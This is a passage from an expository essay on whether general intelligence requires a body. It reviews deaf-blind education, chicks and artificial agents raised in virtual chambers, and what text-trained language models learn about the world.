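Howe first attached labels with raised letters to everyday objects such as a spoon and a key. Bridgman learned to tell the labels apart by touch, and when Howe gave her loose copies, she placed each one on the right object. He then gave her separate letters, which she learned to arrange into the same words. Howe thought that until then she had only imitated him, much as a clever dog learns tricks. After weeks of practice, she seemed to realise that she could use these signs to tell another person what was in her mind. She then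 learned the manual alphabet, in which one person spells words into another's hand, and later studied arithmetic and geography and wrote letters to people.

Her education is an example of grounding, because she learned her first words by holding the objects they stood for. It also shows that one working sense can be enough to learn a language and discuss things too far away to touch. However, she could see and hear for two years before her illness and may have kept something from that time. Helen Keller, who later graduated from college, could also see and hear until she was 19 months old. Neither case shows what would happen to a child who had never seen or heard anything.

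### What these people still had

These cases don't show that people could do without sight, hearing and most movement all at once, because each person had another way to get much of what the missing sense or movement would have provided. The blind adults could hear, touch and walk around. The children with muscular atrophy could see, hear and feel, and Bridgman could explore anything within reach of her hands.

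They also had living bodies that felt hunger and pain, and brains shaped by the evolution of ancestors who could see and move. People may even have some knowledge of limbs they were born without. Relias Media's *Novel Phenomenal Experience* describes a woman born with almost no arms or legs who had felt complete forearms and legs all her life. This is a single case, and none of the eight people in Vannuscorps and Caramazza's study reported such feelings, so it is only weak evidence that evolution can supply part of what a child would otherwise learn by moving.

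Other people made up for much of what these children and adults lacked. In Milan, parents taught the examiners to read their children's signals. Howe spent months teaching a handful of words, and blind people learn about animals through a language created mostly by sighted people. A child who can barely move can still ask someone to fetch a toy, much as Ma and Narayanan's imagined software agent relies on a human helper.

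These cases show that general intelligence does not require sight, working arms or the ability to walk. A defender of embodiment can still hold that a child needs some sensorimotor loop, even one as narrow as moving the eyes and pressing a switch. That is much less than a full human body, and a simulator could provide it more easily. But nobody knows how much a learner without an evolved brain or caregivers would need from that loop.

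## Chicks raised in virtual chambers, and artificial agents raised in copies of them

In controlled rearing, an experimenter controls what an animal experiences from birth or hatching. Justin and Samantha Wood, who study the origins of vision at Indiana University, hatch chicks in darkness and raise each one alone in a chamber where it sees only virtual objects on two screens. Their group then builds a digital twin of the experiment, a simulated copy in which an artificial agent is trained and given the same test. Most comparisons between animals and machines are hard to interpret because the two learned from different experience, and a digital twin removes much of that difference.

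Neural networks trained on images from a virtual chamber can learn to recognise an object from new angles, but agents that have to move around the chamber themselves have mostly failed tests that nearly every chick passes.

### Growing up with one object

Chicks can walk on their first day and survive without a parent, so an experimenter can control everything they see. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see in their first days, normally their mother, and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore test whether a chick recognises its object without having to train the chick. They show the object on one of two screens and an unfamiliar object on the other, and record where the chick stands.

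The best-known of these experiments, *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* (Wood, 2013), tested whether chicks could recognise an object from angles they had never seen. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in detail. The 35 chicks hatched in the dark, and researchers wearing night-vision goggles carried them to white plastic chambers measuring 66 by 42 centimetres. For a week, each chick lived with one virtual object that rocked through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, the chick had a 20-minute test every hour, with its own object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object.

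The chicks recognised their object from the familiar range of views and from all 11 new ranges. This was difficult because turning an object could change its image more than swapping it for the other object. A chick that preferred the closest match to the image it remembered would often have stood by the wrong screen.

Chicks can learn to recognise objects from even less experience. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) found that three images of an object, each turned 15 degrees from the last, were enough for chicks to recognise it from new angles. But the kind of experience matters. Pandey and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which chicks failed to develop normal recognition if their object moved too fast or jerkily. According to *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks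 raised with line drawings of objects performed at chance even after more than 100 hours with them, although they could see ordinary surfaces on the walls, the floor and their food.

The screens also limited what the chicks could learn by moving. A chick can see the back of a real object by walking around it, but these chicks saw new sides of an object only when it turned on the screen. They evidently did not need to explore an object physically to learn to recognise it, although they could move their heads and choose where to stand throughout.

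### Objects that teleport while hidden

Object permanence is the expectation that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that babies develop it at eight or nine months, but later experiments found signs of it in much younger babies. Chicks show it within days of hatching. In 1998 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues reported that five-day-old chicks could find the object they had imprinted on after it disappeared behind one of two screens.

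*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, a 2024 preprint by Wood, Ullman and colleagues, tested whether chicks need experience to learn that hidden objects still exist. The researchers raised eight chicks for four days in a virtual room where nothing ever passed behind anything else. They used grain as food because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape as a solid object does. Then two virtual screens rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one and stayed hidden for two minutes. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen that hid the object. In a harder version, one screen slid in front of the object and carried it back to the side, and seven of the eight chicks chose the correct screen.

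Another eight chicks spent their first four days watching the object disappear and reappear thousands of times. For four of them, it always reappeared from behind the screen it had moved behind, while for the other four it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen, as if it had teleported while hidden. Both worlds were equally predictable, so if chicks learned only from what they saw, the second group should have expected the teleporting. In the tests, the screens stayed up, and all eight chicks spent more time near the screen that the object had moved behind, with the four that had seen only teleporting behaving almost exactly like the others.

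Four chicks are a small group, but they averaged well over a thousand trials each, so the measurements for each bird should be reliable. It is less clear what the chicks expected. A chick that went to where it last saw its object would pass this test without any idea that hidden objects persist. That rule can't explain the harder version of the first experiment, in which the object was last visible in the middle of the room, but a chick that followed whatever moved last would pass both tests. The chicks also had little reason to learn about the teleporting, because the object came back within about 25 seconds whatever they did.

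Wood and colleagues suggest that the expectation forms before hatching, when waves of activity spread across the retina. Each wave is a connected patch that travels along a continuous path, much like the image of a moving object. A brain that learned from these waves could expect objects to move continuously before it saw any, and a critical period might then fix that expectation.

*Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, a forum post that its author calls quick and poorly researched, offers another explanation. A part of the brainstem that directs the eyes and head might keep track of where something worth approaching was last seen, and update that location when things in view move. Evolution would have built this mechanism for a world in which objects persist, and contrary evidence would not change it because it does not learn. A reader of the post proposed a useful test, in which a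 second object comes out from behind the screen hiding the first one and moves behind the other screen. A chick that tracks its own object should stay where it is unless it thinks the two have moved together, while a chick that follows the latest movement should switch screens.

On either explanation, the chicks have a prior that four days of contrary experience did not overturn, though it still depends on some kinds of experience. Wood and colleagues report that chicks raised with an object that visibly jumped from place to place had impaired object permanence. Hidden violations had no such effect, so the prior seems to persist only if objects move smoothly while in view.

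### Agents that had to find their own way

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to newborn animals in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*. An artificial chick passes if it behaves like real chicks that had the same experience growing up.

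Pak and colleagues built a copy of Wood's chamber in a video game engine and raised 312 agents in it. Each had a simple virtual body with a camera on its head and could move forwards or backwards and turn. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal. Each agent's reward came from one of three curiosity algorithms, all of which favoured novelty. One rewarded an agent for reaching views it had failed to predict. After a million steps, the researchers stopped the learning and tested the agents as Wood had tested the chicks.

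All the chicks imprinted, and they spent 88% of their time near their object when the other screen was blank. Only 37% of the agents developed a preference for their object. In the recognition test, 87% of the chicks and 5% of the agents reliably chose the familiar object across new views. Another 21% of the agents reliably chose the unfamiliar object, which was shown from the angle at which they had seen their own object during training. These agents had apparently learned to recognise the image rather than the object. Pak and colleagues conclude that the machines tended towards this view-dependent recognition. It was more common than success, but about three-quarters of the agents didn't reliably choose either object.

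The agents' motivation may explain part of their failure. A chick tries to stay near a familiar object, while these agents earned rewards for finding something new. An agent that never becomes attached to an object has no reason to stand near it in the test, even if it recognises the object. Pak and colleagues doubt that vision was the main problem, because similar visual networks had learned to recognise the objects when they didn't have to control a body.

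### Networks that watched through a moving camera

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, separated seeing from acting. They sent a virtual agent around the chamber to record 80,000 images for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised chicks. They then trained vision transformers on these images. These networks divide an image into patches and learn which patches to attend to. Unlike the convolutional networks common in computer vision, they start with almost no built-in assumptions about how images are organised in space.

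The networks learned without labels, by treating images close together in time as views of the same thing. For each image t, the training reduced the quantity

loss(t) = −log [ (e^(s(t, t+1)/τ) + e^(s(t, t+2)/τ)) / Σ e^(s(t, k)/τ) ], where the sum covers every other image k in the batch.

- s(t, k) measures how similar the network's internal descriptions of images t and k are.
- t+1 and t+2 are the next two images. The camera recorded ten images a second, so the three together cover about 300 milliseconds.
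- τ (tau) sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Pandey and colleagues used 0.5.

Suppose a batch contains only image t, the next two images and two unrelated ones. If the network gives every pair a similarity of 0, each term equals 1, the fraction is 2/4 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the similarity to the next two images to 0.9 and leaves the others at 0, the fraction rises to about 0.86 and the loss falls to 0.15. The network can do this by representing an object by features that stay the same as the object turns, which should also help it recognise the object from new angles.

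To test the transformers, the researchers stopped training them and added a linear classifier, a simple final stage that combines the network's features to identify which of the two objects an image shows. All the transformers matched or outperformed the chicks, although the smallest scored lower than the rest. They improved as they received more images, and larger transformers did not need more images than smaller ones. Convolutional networks trained with a similar rule did slightly better than the transformers.

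If the visual system learns from about ten images a second, as Pandey and colleagues (2024) estimate, a chick that sleeps half the time receives about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in its first week. By that measure, the networks, with 80,000 images, had much less experience than the chicks. However, the networks went through the same images 100 times during training, which a chick can't do, so comparisons of how efficiently chicks and machines learn are rough.

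The same 2024 paper tested many more networks to see how much of their success came from learning. A convolutional network with 34 layers scored 76% before any training because its structure already suits images, so the 50% expected from guessing is a misleading baseline for such a network. Smaller networks had lower scores before training and improved more. One with ten layers improved from 60% to 89%, and one with four layers improved from 53% to 77%. The four-layer network learned only from the order of the images, so its improvement is good evidence that this kind of learning can produce the skill.

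Networks trained instead on video from cameras worn by adults in daily life did about as well overall, although some did better and others worse. For this task, a white room with one object was nearly as good a place to learn as the ordinary world. That may be partly because the network only has to tell two objects apart.

### The help the networks had

The classifier makes it hard to compare the networks with the chicks. It learned from labelled images of both objects, in most cases from 11 of the 12 ranges of views, and then classified images from the twelfth. A chick had seen only one object, from one range, without labels. Even when the researchers trained the classifier on a single range, it had labelled examples of the unfamiliar object. The classifier tests whether the network's features contain enough information to identify an object, but a chick must also use that information to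 decide where to go.

Pandey and colleagues therefore ran a version without labels. They trained a decoder to rebuild images of the one familiar object, then compared how well it rebuilt images of the two objects in the test. For the convolutional network and three of the four transformers, the decoder made larger errors with the unfamiliar object, as expected if the network had recognised the familiar one. The result was highly statistically significant because it came from thousands of images, but the reported statistics imply an average difference of only about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. This is much weaker evidence than the labelled test scores.

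The way the camera moved also helped the networks. A program moved it to random places, keeping it pointed at the object on the way, and turned it in each direction before moving on. The networks therefore never had to discover that the object was worth looking at. They didn't receive the camera's movement commands, and in that respect they were like the passive kittens in Held and Hein's carousel. Recognising an object from new angles evidently doesn't require a learner to match its own commands to what it sees, though avoiding a drop may.

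### One object on one background

Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, corrected the motivation problem. They rewarded each agent according to how much of its view the imprinted object filled, so that the agent would approach the object as a chick does. The task was to separate an object from its background. Each chick had seen one object rotating in front of one picture for five days. The test then showed the object in front of other pictures and from other angles.

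All the chicks recognised their object on the new backgrounds, but none of the agents did, although nearly all had learned to approach the object during training. Garimella and colleagues tried larger visual networks, short-term memory, ten times as much training and an artificial retina that responds to changes in brightness. They also gave agents visual networks that other researchers had trained on large image collections. One of these was Segment Anything, which is designed to separate objects from backgrounds. Parts of these networks picked out the object correctly, but the agents still failed the test.

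Better vision wasn't enough because the object and background always appeared together in training, so an agent earned the same reward for approaching either one. A chick faces the same ambiguity and resolves it correctly, probably by treating parts that move together as separate from whatever stays still. Young babies and people who gain their sight after growing up blind also use movement to separate objects from backgrounds.

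The agents' failure shows that we can't rely on extra training on the same experience to replace the right prior. Other machines might still pass, since these agents used learning methods and visual networks published by 2023. Garimella and colleagues say they tested only a limited number of networks, and they published the test so that others could try it.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | How the machine learned | Who chose its movements | Main measure | Result |
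|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pak and colleagues | Rewards for novelty | The agent | Where it stood | 5% of agents recognised the object across new views |
| Pandey and colleagues (2023) | Linking images close together in time | A program | Classifier trained with labels | All the transformers matched or outperformed the chicks |
| Pandey and colleagues (2024) | Several rules, with and without time | A program | Classifier trained with labels | Every learning rule succeeded |
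| Garimella and colleagues | Rewards for approaching the object | The agent | Where it stood | No agent recognised the object on new backgrounds |

The successful networks only had to learn to see, while the agents also had to learn what to approach and how to reach it. The agents' rewards gave them little guidance about which features of a scene mattered. Learning to control a simulated body made the task harder in these experiments. But the networks benefited from a camera whose movements a person had planned, so the results don't show that bodies hinder learning.

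Some networks learned as well from single images as others did from the order of images. They did so by treating a blurred or recoloured copy as the same picture, but their designers had decided in advance that blur and colour should not matter, which is a prior. Learning from the order of images needs less help of this kind and is closer to what chicks seem to do, since fast or jerky movement disrupts their learning too.

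The networks that learned from time also did well and poorly on the same views as the chicks. Most of them matched the chicks' average pattern across the 12 ranges at least as closely as a typical chick did. This suggests that the networks and chicks relied on similar features, but some views may be harder for any system that works from images. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how similar the underlying processes are.

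### Learning or evolution

In 2013 Wood concluded that "invariant object recognition machinery is an inherent feature of the newborn brain". In the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues withdrew that conclusion. They argued that because networks could learn the skill from the images available to a chick, nobody needs to assume that chicks hatch with it. They now think the newborn brain has a general ability to learn from the order in which things appear, and that this is enough for chicks to learn the skill.

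The networks support the first part of this argument better than the second. They show that the chicks' experience contained enough information to learn from, which many researchers had doubted. They can't show that chicks learn that way, or that general learning is enough to produce a chick's behavior. Something also has to make the chick attend to the object and want to stay near it. In the machine experiments, people supplied that guidance through the camera's program, the labels or the reward.

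The case for evolved structure is strongest where every chick behaves alike. All of them imprinted and separated the object from its background, and those raised with teleporting objects still behaved as if hidden objects stay put. The agents in Pak's experiment developed very different habits from one another, although they had the same design and grew up in the same room. Evolution seems to have limited what a chick can learn to what usually works.

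The two readings are easier to reconcile if they apply to different skills. A chick could learn to recognise an object from new angles, but inherit the tendency to follow things that move and to look for them where they disappeared. Retinal waves blur the distinction between learned and inherited skills, because the brain generates this activity and learns from it before hatching, but evolution provides the material. Whatever the chick gains from the waves would still be a prior. Pandey and colleagues suggest that such waves could give a general learning system the structure of a convolutional network before the animal sees anything.

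For a machine, having a prior matters more than where it comes from. Wood and colleagues suggest training artificial networks on simulated retinal waves before they see anything else, and a designer could also build in a preference for moving objects. Neither would require a physical body. The chicks' advantage over the agents is poor evidence that a learner needs a body, because the chicks also differed from the agents in their brains and drives.

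The chicks' success is not evidence for purely virtual training either, because only the objects they saw were virtual. They walked on a real floor, ate real grain and felt hunger and cold. The agents had a single goal and a body that could do little more than move and turn. Researchers could make the comparison closer by giving the agents several needs to balance, as Garimella and colleagues propose, or by linking the virtual camera to a real chick's head to record exactly what it sees.

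Nearly all of this evidence also comes from one research group and concerns a few visual skills. A chick that recognises its object from behind has solved a difficult problem in vision, but networks with no other abilities can solve it too. Testing whether an agent can learn a wider range of skills in simulation requires larger virtual worlds containing more than one object and two screens.

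## Language models that learned from text

Large language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, without seeing or touching the world that most of it describes. This makes them the clearest test of how much a learner can pick up without a body, although people with bodies wrote nearly all of that text. Models trained this way capture a great deal about facts, categories and relationships, but less about how it feels to do things with a body. Their internal maps can also contain errors that ordinary use does not reveal. Many recent models also learn from images and sound, so some of the best evidence about text alone comes from older or smaller models.

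### Predicting the next word

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, or list of numbers. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the model uses the tokens so far to estimate a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to make the token that really came next more probable. For a passage of T tokens, training reduces the quantity

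loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens), where the sum covers every token in the passage.

Suppose a story reads, "Anna had four eggs. She broke two into a pan and dropped one on the floor. The number she had left was", and the next word is "one". A model that has learned only that a small number usually follows might give "one", "two", "three" and "four" a probability of 0.25 each, for a loss of 1.39 on that word (using natural logarithms). A model that keeps track of the eggs might give "one" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. No model can memorise every possible story about eggs, so keeping track of what the text describes lowers the loss across many passages.

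Training rewards a language model for tracking the world only as far as this improves its predictions. If a shortcut predicts the next word equally well, the loss does not favour a better model of the world over the shortcut. Training also does not reward knowledge that makes no difference to what people write.

Developers usually train a chatbot further after this stage. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question by how helpful and truthful they are. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give answers that people would rank highly.

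### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad's symbol grounding problem concerns any machine that has only symbols to work with, like a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. People who know the language can understand the machine's output, but Harnad says its meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

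A dictionary helps a reader who already knows some of the words. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the phrase "a horse with stripes". According to *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), the reader must first have learned enough words without a dictionary, almost certainly by learning to pick out objects through sensing and moving.

Harnad was criticising programs that followed hand-written rules, and he hoped that neural networks could help connect symbols to the senses. Bender and Koller (2020) extended the argument to neural language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They argue that because a text corpus contains only the expressions, a system trained on it cannot learn what speakers intend by them, however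 much text it receives.

They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one person will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that person's place.

The octopus manages small talk well, because its replies only have to sound right. Then the person on the other island sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends back a compliment it has seen before. When a bear later attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller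 gave it a similar plea.

The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has not held up well. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models often gave plausible answers to the catapult question. This is partly because the octopus had read only two people's messages, while a language model has read far more, including text about knots, levers and bears.

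The claim about meaning does not depend on that prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a version in which the people on the islands never notice the switch, and many readers would still feel that the octopus means nothing by its messages. The claim is also still common. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) teaches that text is as ungrounded as any other symbol. But the claim about meaning does not affect definitions of AGI based on competence.

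### How a vector could refer to uranium

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, and argue that only one of them, referential grounding, addresses Harnad's problem. Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents. Linking the word "football" to a picture of a football or the feeling of kicking one does not explain this connection, because the picture and the feeling are representations too.

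They adopt two conditions from philosophical theories of how brain states can be about things. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state for carrying that information. The second condition makes errors possible. A brain cell that evolved to detect edges makes a mistake if it fires when no edge is there, whereas smoke can't be wrong about a fire because nothing selected it to carry information.

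Text meets the first condition indirectly, because its writers dealt with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think and talk about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models are connected to the world through testimony in the same way. Training on human rankings of a model's answers could meet the second condition. If people reward true answers, training preserves the internal states that help the model produce them, and those states then have the function of tracking facts.

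In a blog post about the final, 2026 version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Attaching a robot to a language model does not help the model's words refer to things if a separate controller does all the moving. They think newer systems are more interesting because these learn from images, body positions and actions together.

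In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a reply to the first version, Harnad rejected the argument. He agrees that most words can get their meaning through other words, and he and his colleagues found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But he argues that a learner has to ground those 1,000 directly, by recognising and handling the things they stand for. In his view, blind people have direct experience to build on, unlike a model that has only text. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (2026), agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

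Much of this dispute is about the word "grounding". Harnad defines it as an ability to recognise and handle things, which a text-only model lacks by definition. Coelho Mollo and Millière define it by a history of information and selection, which such a model can have, but they say that grounded states would not prove that a model understands language. Harnad's requirement is fairly modest, since a system that can identify apples in photographs already meets part of it, and the 1,000 words he wants grounded this way are a small fraction of a language.

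### Thinkers without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2024) argues against the claim that thought requires senses. Critics use this claim to argue that language models cannot think, since they have no senses. Chalmers takes the claim to mean that nothing can think unless it can sense or once could.

Chalmers asks readers to imagine a "pure thinker", which has never had any senses or mental images. It might be an AI that thinks only about arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two, and then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This seems conceivable. Chalmers argues that whatever is conceivable is possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so he looks for reasons to think a pure thinker is impossible.

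He considers theories that build concepts from sensory experience and theories that treat thought as partly bodily, among others. He accepts a weak version of each. Some concepts, such as red, probably involve the senses. Only the strong versions, which say that every thought involves the senses or the body, would rule out a pure thinker. He finds little support for these, especially for thoughts about numbers.

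A reader who doubts that conceivable things are generally possible will not accept the argument. It also addresses only whether a thinker without senses could exist, not how one could develop. Chalmers says that a person born with no working senses would very probably never develop the ability to think. His main historical example, from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, is a man created fully developed, floating in a void with nothing to feel. Chalmers makes it hard to insist that thought by its nature requires a body, but whether a learner can develop the ability to think through text is an empirical question.

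### A game board inside a network

Researchers can test whether prediction produces a model of the world by looking inside a network. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. The network received only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", from 20 million randomly generated games, without the rules or a picture of the board.

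After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not just memorised games, the researchers trained another network on data that left out every game starting with one particular opening move. There are four possible opening moves, so this removed almost a quarter of all possible games. The second network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on the excluded games.

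Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network that extracts information from another network's internal activity, to classify each square as black, white or empty. Its error rate was about 1.7%, compared with 26% on a network with random weights. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also edited the activity until the probe's output matched a different board. The network's predictions changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could have led to it. They included an average of about 0.1 wrong moves per position for the new board, compared with 2.7 without the edit.

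This is strong evidence that learning to predict a sequence can produce an internal model of what produced it. It also gives Coelho Mollo and Millière an example of internal states that training selected because they track something, without using human rankings. In 2023 Neel Nanda and two colleagues found that even a very simple probe could recover the board from the network if it classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, because the network represented discs that way rather than by colour.

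In 2025, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, drew attention to a later analysis suggesting that the network works out the board from many local rules, each suited to certain patterns of moves. The same year, however, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and again found that they learned features of the board. Whether many local rules count as a world model is partly a matter of definition, but relying on them affects how the network handles unusual positions.

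Othello is also an unusually easy case because a list of moves determines the position of every disc, while any written description of a kitchen leaves out some details.

### Places, colours and taxi routes

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the Llama 2 language models the names of almost 40,000 places and trained a simple probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. For the largest model, the probe explained about 91% of the variation in location among places outside its training data. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures had died and when films, songs and books had come out. For locations within New York City, the probe explained less than half of the variation, perhaps because people rarely write about where one building stands in relation to another.

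The probe did worse on places in a country that Gurnee and Tegmark had left out of its training. Part of the apparent map may therefore have come from the probe learning where each country is. Even so, a model trained only on text had stored much of the information needed to place cities on a globe. Ma and Narayanan cite the result to support the view that text can ground meaning, though they say their own argument does not depend on that view.

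Text also conveys relationships between colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3, a text-trained model from 2020, examples of colour names with the numbers that computers use to display those colours. It could then give suitable numbers for other colour names. Like many blind adults, the model had learned how colours relate to each other without seeing them. In a related test, it learned directions such as left and north in grids made of text characters. It could still apply them after the researchers rotated the whole grid, which it could not have done with memorised phrases alone.

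A network can give valid directions without having learned an accurate map. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and found valid routes. But when the researchers used the networks' output to reconstruct the street map the networks had apparently learned, it included streets that don't exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles.

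The problem appeared when the researchers introduced detours. They sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, so it had to find a new route, which a person with a map of the city could easily do. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the success rate of the network trained on shortest routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

The lack of a body doesn't explain the failure, because another network without one coped with detours much better after training on random routes through the same streets. It had seen many ways of getting from one corner to another, including bad ones, while the first had seen almost nothing but efficient routes. Vafa's team found the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games did not. In both cases, variety in the data mattered more than expertise.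 A learner that moves around for itself may get this variety naturally, because it makes mistakes and has to recover from them.

The worry remains with newer models. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces between the bodies, its answers followed a pattern that did not match Newton's law of gravity and that changed from one set of solar systems to another. Several leading general-purpose models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, also failed to recover the law when given examples of the forces, although it must have appeared many times in their training texts.

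In the Chinese science magazine article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, Jiang (2026) reports Mitchell's view that language models still make many errors about space and physical scenes, for instance when a user uploads a map and asks about it. This is an expert's general impression, not a measurement, and the models change every few months. The taxi result is better read as a warning that success on typical questions doesn't show that a model has learned the structure behind them. A good test therefore has to include the equivalent of the taxi study's closed streets.

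### What models know about smells and footballs

If text is a poor substitute for sensory experience, models should differ most from people on words tied to the senses and the body. Earlier evidence was fairly encouraging. In a study published in 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, musical notes, tastes and other sensations were. The answers correlated with human judgements in all six areas tested and reproduced the colour wheel.

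Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They took people's ratings of about 4,400 English words from two existing surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with about 3,500, and gave the same questions to models from OpenAI and Google. Some questions had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. Others were about how strongly people experience what the word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and a third group was about how much they experience it through actions of the hands, feet, mouth, head or torso.

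The models matched people best on ratings unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory ratings and worst on movement ratings. Models that were also trained on images came closer to people on ratings related to vision. This suggests that text lacks some information that images can partly supply.

The two studies are fairly easy to reconcile because they asked about different things. Marjieh's team asked about relations within one sense, such as whether a particular red is closer to orange or to purple, and writers often make such comparisons. Xu's team asked how much a thing involves the legs or the torso, which people rarely mention because their readers have similar bodies. The movement questions also suit a language model badly. A person asked how much they experience a ball through their feet can answer from memory, but the model has to predict what such a person would say.

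Neither study tested skill. A model could rate the word "football" exactly as people do and still be unable to kick a football. Unusual ratings also don't necessarily show poor understanding, since someone with an unusual body might give them and still understand the word perfectly well.

Text-only models may also contain more information about perception than their ordinary answers show. In 2025 Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung instructed such models to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described. The models' internal representations became more similar to those of networks trained on images or sounds. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite earlier work in which researchers found simple mathematical mappings between the vectors of text-only and image-only models, and the match improved as the models grew. Models trained on quite different inputs can evidently develop partly similar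 representations of the world.

### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

A body lets a learner test its ideas, as when a baby drops a spoon and finds out whether letting go makes it fall. A reader sees only what somebody else chose to record. Ma and Narayanan argue that a learner must therefore interact with the world to understand causes, and that a program that doesn't could not generalise beyond its training.

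In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to experiment without doing any experiments during training. They built small puzzles with five variables, some of which influenced others. An expert program changed variables one at a time to find the connections, then used those connections to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a network to predict the expert's next action from recordings of this process. The network did not act during training.

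The researchers then let the network act on puzzles whose patterns of causes had never appeared in training. It ran useful experiments, worked out the new connections and scored close to the best possible result. The network had learned the strategy of experimenting first, since imitating the expert's final choices would not have been enough when the right choices were different in each new puzzle.

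Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model had to discover which feature of some objects, such as shape or colour, determined the correct choice. After reading a few examples that included explanations, it could find the answer by experimenting, even when that feature had never been the correct one in the examples.

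The recordings worked because they included the expert's actions. A learner that sees only that two things occur together often can't tell which causes the other, but it can learn this from a record of someone changing one and observing the other. The passive kitten in the carousel had no record of its partner's actions. Human text contains many descriptions of interventions, including recipes, scientific papers, and complaints that a repair made things worse.

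Ma and Narayanan are still right that an agent needs some interaction to discover the causes in a new situation. Lampinen's network interacted only at test time, with a simulated puzzle. His result counts against the stronger view that an agent must practise acting to learn how to investigate.

A language model that knows a strategy may not use it. In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues had models play a simple gambling game in which a good player tries every option before settling on the best. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the researchers summarised its past results and prompted it to reason step by step. In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave newer models a text version of a puzzle that psychologists use with children, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. The models did well when any one of the right objects was enough, but often went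 wrong when the machine needed two together. Adults tend to make the same mistake, so the models may have picked up the bias from human text.

### Has a four-year-old seen more data than a language model?

Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that text contains too little information. In 2024 he compared the data in a large training corpus with the visual data that reaches a child's brain by the age of four. In later talks he used a lower estimate for the visual data and a larger corpus.

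| Assumption | 2024 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Fibres in the two optic nerves | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| **Child's visual data** | **1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes** | **1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes** |
| Tokens in the corpus | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **Text data** | **2 × 10¹³ bytes** | **9 × 10¹³ bytes** |
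| Child's data divided by text data | about 58 | about 1.3 |

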